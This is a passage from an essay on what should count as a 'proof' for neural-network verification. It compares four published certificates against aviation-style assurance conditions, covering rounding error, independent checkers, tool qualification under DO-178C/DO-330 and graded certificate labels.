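The journal's referees check the human argument that reduces a problem to a computation. For a network, this reduction is the choice of f and D, so somebody other than the developer should review both. *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* (Brown, Delseny and colleagues, 2010) describes draft aviation rules that include a good test for such a review. The formal statement must be a "conservative representation" of the informal requirement, meaning that whenever the formal statement holds, the requirement must hold too. If the requirement is that a network never gives the all-clear on a collision course, a D that contains only head-on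 approaches fails this test. The draft rules also require engineers to show that the requirements are complete, with a required output for every input condition.

The requirement to control round-off error carries over almost unchanged. Every step that a positive result depends on needs outward rounding or exact arithmetic, but the search for a proof doesn't.

The journal's "surveyable code" is harder to apply to AI, because modern verifiers are too large for anyone to establish that they are correct by reading them. A better equivalent is a small, separate program that checks the evidence for each "yes" from the verifier. A Lipschitz check is short enough to need no separate checker, provided that people can read or verify the certifier itself.

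A requirement for redundant calculation should require a second implementation, since running the same program twice would repeat a programmer's mistake. The two programs also have to differ enough to avoid making the same error. Pothon (2015) describes this as the aim of the aviation rules in *Dissimilar tools*, a personal reading of them. Separate developers or a different technical approach can help. Pothon adds that the tools can't share libraries, and that even a common programming language may be a problem, because both tools then rely on the same compiler or interpreter. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT would fail this test because they shared the library that led each of them to certify nine planted failures.

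The journal keeps the code, documentation and output on its website. For a network, the developer should release the weights as well, and the certificate should identify the exact file, because retraining produces a different function. A company that refuses to publish its weights could deposit them with an auditor, but then everyone else has to trust the auditor.

A certificate for a network should state which number formats, hardware and orders of operations it covers. Mathematicians never needed such a condition for results like the Kepler conjecture, because theorems aren't deployed as software. Aviation has had a similar problem for years, since a proof about source code doesn't automatically apply to the machine code that a compiler produces from it. Under the draft rules that Brown and colleagues describe, engineers have to show separately that compilation preserves the proven property.

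The other addition is a written account of how f and D relate to actual events, such as sensor errors and pilots' reaction times, with evidence for each assumption. The aviation draft similarly requires engineers to describe and justify every assumption behind a formal analysis, including those about the target computer and the limits on its data.

### Four published certificates

The table applies these conditions to four cases: the smoothing certificates of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter; Murray's repaired Lipschitz check; the Van der Pol example of Bechihi and Kapnopoulos; and the Marabou proofs that Desmartin and colleagues checked in Imandra. It omits whether the files were released, since a developer can fix that at any time.

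| Condition | Smoothing | Lipschitz check | Lyapunov function, dReal | Marabou proof, Imandra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reduction | Yes, for small changes to an image | Yes, for small changes to an input | Partly: the certified region needs another check | Partly: nobody has verified the conversion into equations |
| Rounding under control | Only with the later repair | Yes | Yes, if dReal's libraries are correct | Yes, by exact arithmetic |
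| Small checker | No, but readers can repeat the sampling | No, about 2,000 lines of audited Python | No | Yes, with its own proof |
| Second implementation | Yes | Only for the exact-arithmetic part | None reported | Yes, in C++ |
| Deployed arithmetic | Yes, with the repair and a repeatable network | Yes, for standard rounding | Not needed | No |
| Link to the world | No | No | No | No |

None of the four meets every condition, and they fall short in different places.

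A smoothing certificate supports the claim that the ideal smoothed classifier keeps its answer within the radius, with at most a 0.1 percent chance that an unlucky sample made the certificate false. This claim requires the repair by Voráček and Hein, which rounds the noisy values to whole brightness steps. With the repair, smoothing handles deployed arithmetic well, because its theorem holds for any base classifier, including a network that rounds. If the network always gives the same output for the same input, its rounding can't make the certificate false.

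With the Lipschitz check, a user can claim that the single-precision network itself gives the same answer at every input within ε. No other certificate in the table gives an exact guarantee about a network as it runs. The claim still depends on Murray's unverified Python program and on the hardware rounding each operation in the standard way.

The Lyapunov example needs no condition on deployed arithmetic, because its network only defines V and never controls anything. The certificate is about the oscillator's equations. A referee would still have two things to check in the reduction.

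*Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (Bechihi and Kapnopoulos, 2025) proves that V decreases along trajectories in each of many small squares, and combines the squares into the certified region. This doesn't guarantee that trajectories stay in the region, because one that starts near the outer edge could cross into an unchecked square, where V might rise. The argument does work for a level set of V (all the states where V is at most some number c) that lies entirely inside the squares. The paper doesn't describe a check for this, although dReal could do it by confirming that V exceeds c along the region's outer edges.

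A referee would also want to know whether the hand-derived formula covers the small disc of radius 0.0001 that dReal skipped. For the Van der Pol equations, it covers the whole disc if no weight in the network's first layer is larger than 60. Weights that large would be unusual, so the formula very probably does cover the disc. Anyone with the trained weights could check this in a minute, which is a good reason to publish them.

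A Marabou proof checked in Imandra establishes that a list of equations, bounds and ReLU conditions has no solution. If the list describes the network correctly, the network has the property in exact arithmetic, but the certificate doesn't cover rounding. Desmartin and colleagues have published the checker's source code, and when a proof fails, the checker can identify the faulty part. Marabou answers some questions during preprocessing without producing a proof, so the checker can't verify those answers.

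### Why the word "proof" should be hard to earn

The argument for strict rules is that people tend to stop checking once they have a proof. Aviation standards explicitly allow engineers to replace reviews and some tests with a formal analysis. If the certificate is false, no one runs the tests that might have exposed the fault.

A practical engineer could reply that there is little reason to worry about rounding error when physical uncertainty is far larger. If an aircraft's distance readings can be off by 50 feet, that error is some 400,000 times the gap between neighbouring single-precision numbers at a distance of 1,800 feet, which is about 0.0001 feet.

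This comparison is right about the inputs, but a wider D already accounts for sensor error. A wider D does not account for rounding inside the network or the verifier, which can change the result completely even when every input is exact, as in 2^24 + 1 − 2^24.

The engineer is right, though, that a team with limited money should improve the world model first. If the world model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, removing a one-in-a-billion doubt about the arithmetic barely changes the risk of an accident. The team can still describe its certificate accurately, as a proof about an ideal network.

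The argument's next premise is that training and search can find and exploit a verifier's errors. Suppose a verifier wrongly certifies one unsafe network in a thousand, at random. If a team submits a single unsafe network, the verifier will probably reject it. But if an automated search submits candidates until one passes, and would go through 2,000 unsafe networks before reaching a safe one, it has about an 86 percent chance of stopping at a false certificate. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the search stops at the first certificate, whether or not it is correct.

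Someone can do this deliberately with a simple trick. Murray tampered with the MNIST network by adding one million to every unit in the last hidden layer and adjusting the final layer to subtract the effect. The two changes almost cancel in exact arithmetic, but on the computer they made the rounding errors about a million times larger. L stayed the same because it doesn't depend on added constants.

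The best objection is that naturally trained networks show no such failures. Murray's search found no false certificates for them at the usual radii, and all 208,020 certificates that Xie and Alanwar re-checked passed. This is good evidence when a developer has trained a small network in the ordinary way and never used the verifier to select it. But the certificate doesn't show how the network was made. A buyer who downloads a network from a stranger, or a company that uses a verifier inside an automated search, can't assume that the network resembles the ones in those tests.

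The last premise is that closing the gaps has become practical. For small networks this is largely true. Murray found that the repaired Lipschitz check and the older verifier ERAN both kept all their certificates in double precision after allowing for rounding. A developer who can run a small network in double precision therefore has little excuse for ignoring rounding. AI tools have also made formal proofs much easier to write, as the recent formalisations of Fermat's theorem and the classification of finite simple groups show.

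In single precision, allowing for rounding reduces verified accuracy (the share of test inputs that are both certified and correctly classified) much more with some methods than with others. Murray compared how much of it each method kept. With measurements, the Lipschitz check kept at least 98.3 percent on four image networks and 76.6 percent on CIFAR-10. ERAN kept 99.6 percent on MNIST but between 1.3 and 70 percent on the other four, even though Murray deliberately undercounted its rounding errors. Most other verifiers that account for rounding have run only on much smaller networks, in one case with images of 7 by 7 pixels.

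Network size is also a concern for the Lipschitz check. When Murray widened the hidden layers of a network for particle collisions from 128 units to 1,024, the loss from rounding rose from 0.4 to 5.9 percentage points. Measurements kept the loss to at most 1.4 points. That is modest, but 1,024 units is small by current standards, and these experiments don't show how large the loss would be for a network with a billion parameters.

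Strict rules could therefore leave large models with no certificate at all, which is the strongest objection to them. They could even make people less safe. If a regulator accepted only networks with proofs, a company might replace an accurate network with a much less accurate one that it can certify. The best provably robust networks that Hwang and colleagues report for CIFAR-10 are wrong more than a third of the time, and a proof of robustness doesn't correct those errors.

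The reply is that a strict rule about the word "proof" need not restrict deployment. Developers could still use smoothing certificates, test results and safety cases for large models, but couldn't call them proofs. If a regulator demands a proof before deployment, this reply fails, and the regulator has to show that the certified network is safer overall. That may be easy for an aircraft controller with five inputs, but it may currently be impossible for an image classifier in a car.

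### Evidence in proportion to risk

Safety engineers rarely use a single threshold. DO-178C, the main guidance for airborne software, has five levels based on the worst result of a failure, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). *Are You Qualified For This Position?* (Cofer, 2015) counts 71 objectives for level A. Test results are only a small part of the evidence, and an applicant who runs 1,000 tests also has to explain why 1,000 are enough.

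The supplement on formal methods, DO-333, requires the method of analysis to be sound. As Cofer points out, it does not require the same of the tool, and peer-reviewed papers about the method are the usual evidence. Trust in the program comes under a separate document on tool qualification, DO-330. The requirements there depend on what could go wrong:

- A code generator could insert an error into the flight software, so for level A software it has to meet the strictest requirements, TQL-1.
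- A verifier could only fail to detect an error. It needs just TQL-5, the lightest level, even for level A software, and its users can qualify it with tests showing that it does what they need.
- If engineers also use the verifier's answer to justify dropping other work, level A and B software requires TQL-4. The verifier then has to meet essentially the same objectives as the flight software itself.

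At TQL-5, aviation demands less of a verifier's code than the *Annals* does. The faulty versions of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT might well have passed, because their method was sound on paper and ordinary tests could easily have missed the bug. Aviation can tolerate this because it doesn't rely on the proof alone. Brown and colleagues say the program that actually runs will always have to be tested. The requirements become much stricter when people want to use a proof to justify dropping other work, which is the situation that worries advocates of strict rules.

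Cofer opposes raising the standard for every tool because that could discourage engineers from using formal methods. One alternative in the talk is to qualify a small proof checker instead of the whole verifier. Another is to run two independent tools and compare their answers, though Cofer thinks at least one would probably still need to be qualified. *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, a NASA study, examined existing tools in detail and proposed ways around the obstacles to qualifying them.

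The industrial standard IEC 61508 also has graded requirements. For systems in continuous use, each of its four safety integrity levels limits the rate of dangerous failures, from fewer than one in 100,000 hours at level 1 to fewer than one in 100 million at level 4. Under the zero-failure bound from sampled checks, showing with 95 percent confidence that a system meets level 1 takes about 300,000 hours of testing without a failure, which 34 machines could complete in a year. Level 4 takes 300 million hours, or 34,000 machines running for a year. Testing under realistic conditions can therefore support a claim at the lowest level, but it is rarely practical at the highest, where a proof becomes much more valuable.

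Aviation's rules for machine learning are unfinished. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) set a target of June 2026 for publishing the first joint industry standard on building and assuring machine-learning systems. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with an analysis of reinforcement learning to follow in mid-2027.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released draft guidance that extends to reinforcement learning and operations with no human present, and took comments until August. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a study with Collins Aerospace, found that formal methods can help assess a network's stability and robustness, but it did not recommend particular tools.

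In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) argues that the effort spent on assurance should match both the safety risk and how much people rely on the system. Tools may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies their outputs. If people rely on an unverified output in safety-related work, the tool should be qualified at a level that fits the risk. Even a fast verifier with code full of shortcuts would seem to satisfy this approach if an independent checker re-examined every "yes" it gave.

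### One threshold or several labels

Graded labels would let developers describe weaker certificates accurately without discarding them. Four would cover most of the certificates in use:

| Label | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | The property holds for the network as it runs, with rounding under control and evidence that others can check | Murray's repaired check, once somebody independent has audited the program |
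| Proved for the ideal network | The property holds in exact arithmetic | A Marabou proof checked in Imandra |
| Statistically bounded | A stated number limits the chance of failure, or the chance that the certificate is false | A smoothing certificate |
| Tested | A search found no failure | SobolBox's answers in the 2026 competition |

A certificate about physical equations, like the Lyapunov example, can receive the first label only for those equations. A safety claim under any of the labels also needs the stated link to the world.

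The labels don't form a simple ranking. A repaired smoothing certificate allows a small chance of error but covers the deployed network's rounding, while a Marabou proof has no sampling error but covers only the ideal network. Someone worried about a malicious supplier might reasonably prefer the smoothing certificate. The label "statistically bounded" also needs more detail than the others, because its number could be either the chance that the certificate is false or the share of inputs that fail.

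Labels also have drawbacks. A respectable-sounding lower label gives developers a reason to stop early, when a single threshold would have given them a reason to reach it. Readers may also forget the qualifications and remember only that the network "has a certificate". Regulators can deal with the first problem by requiring a particular label for each level of risk, as aviation does with its tools. The second is harder, and the best protection is to keep the threshold for "proved" strict, so that at least one label needs no qualifications about arithmetic.

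On balance, labels are better than a single threshold, and the annual verification competition would be an easy place to try them. It now awards the same 10 points for a proof and a guess. Entrants could instead label each answer, earn more for "proved" than for "tested", and lose far more if someone finds a counterexample to an answer they labeled "proved".
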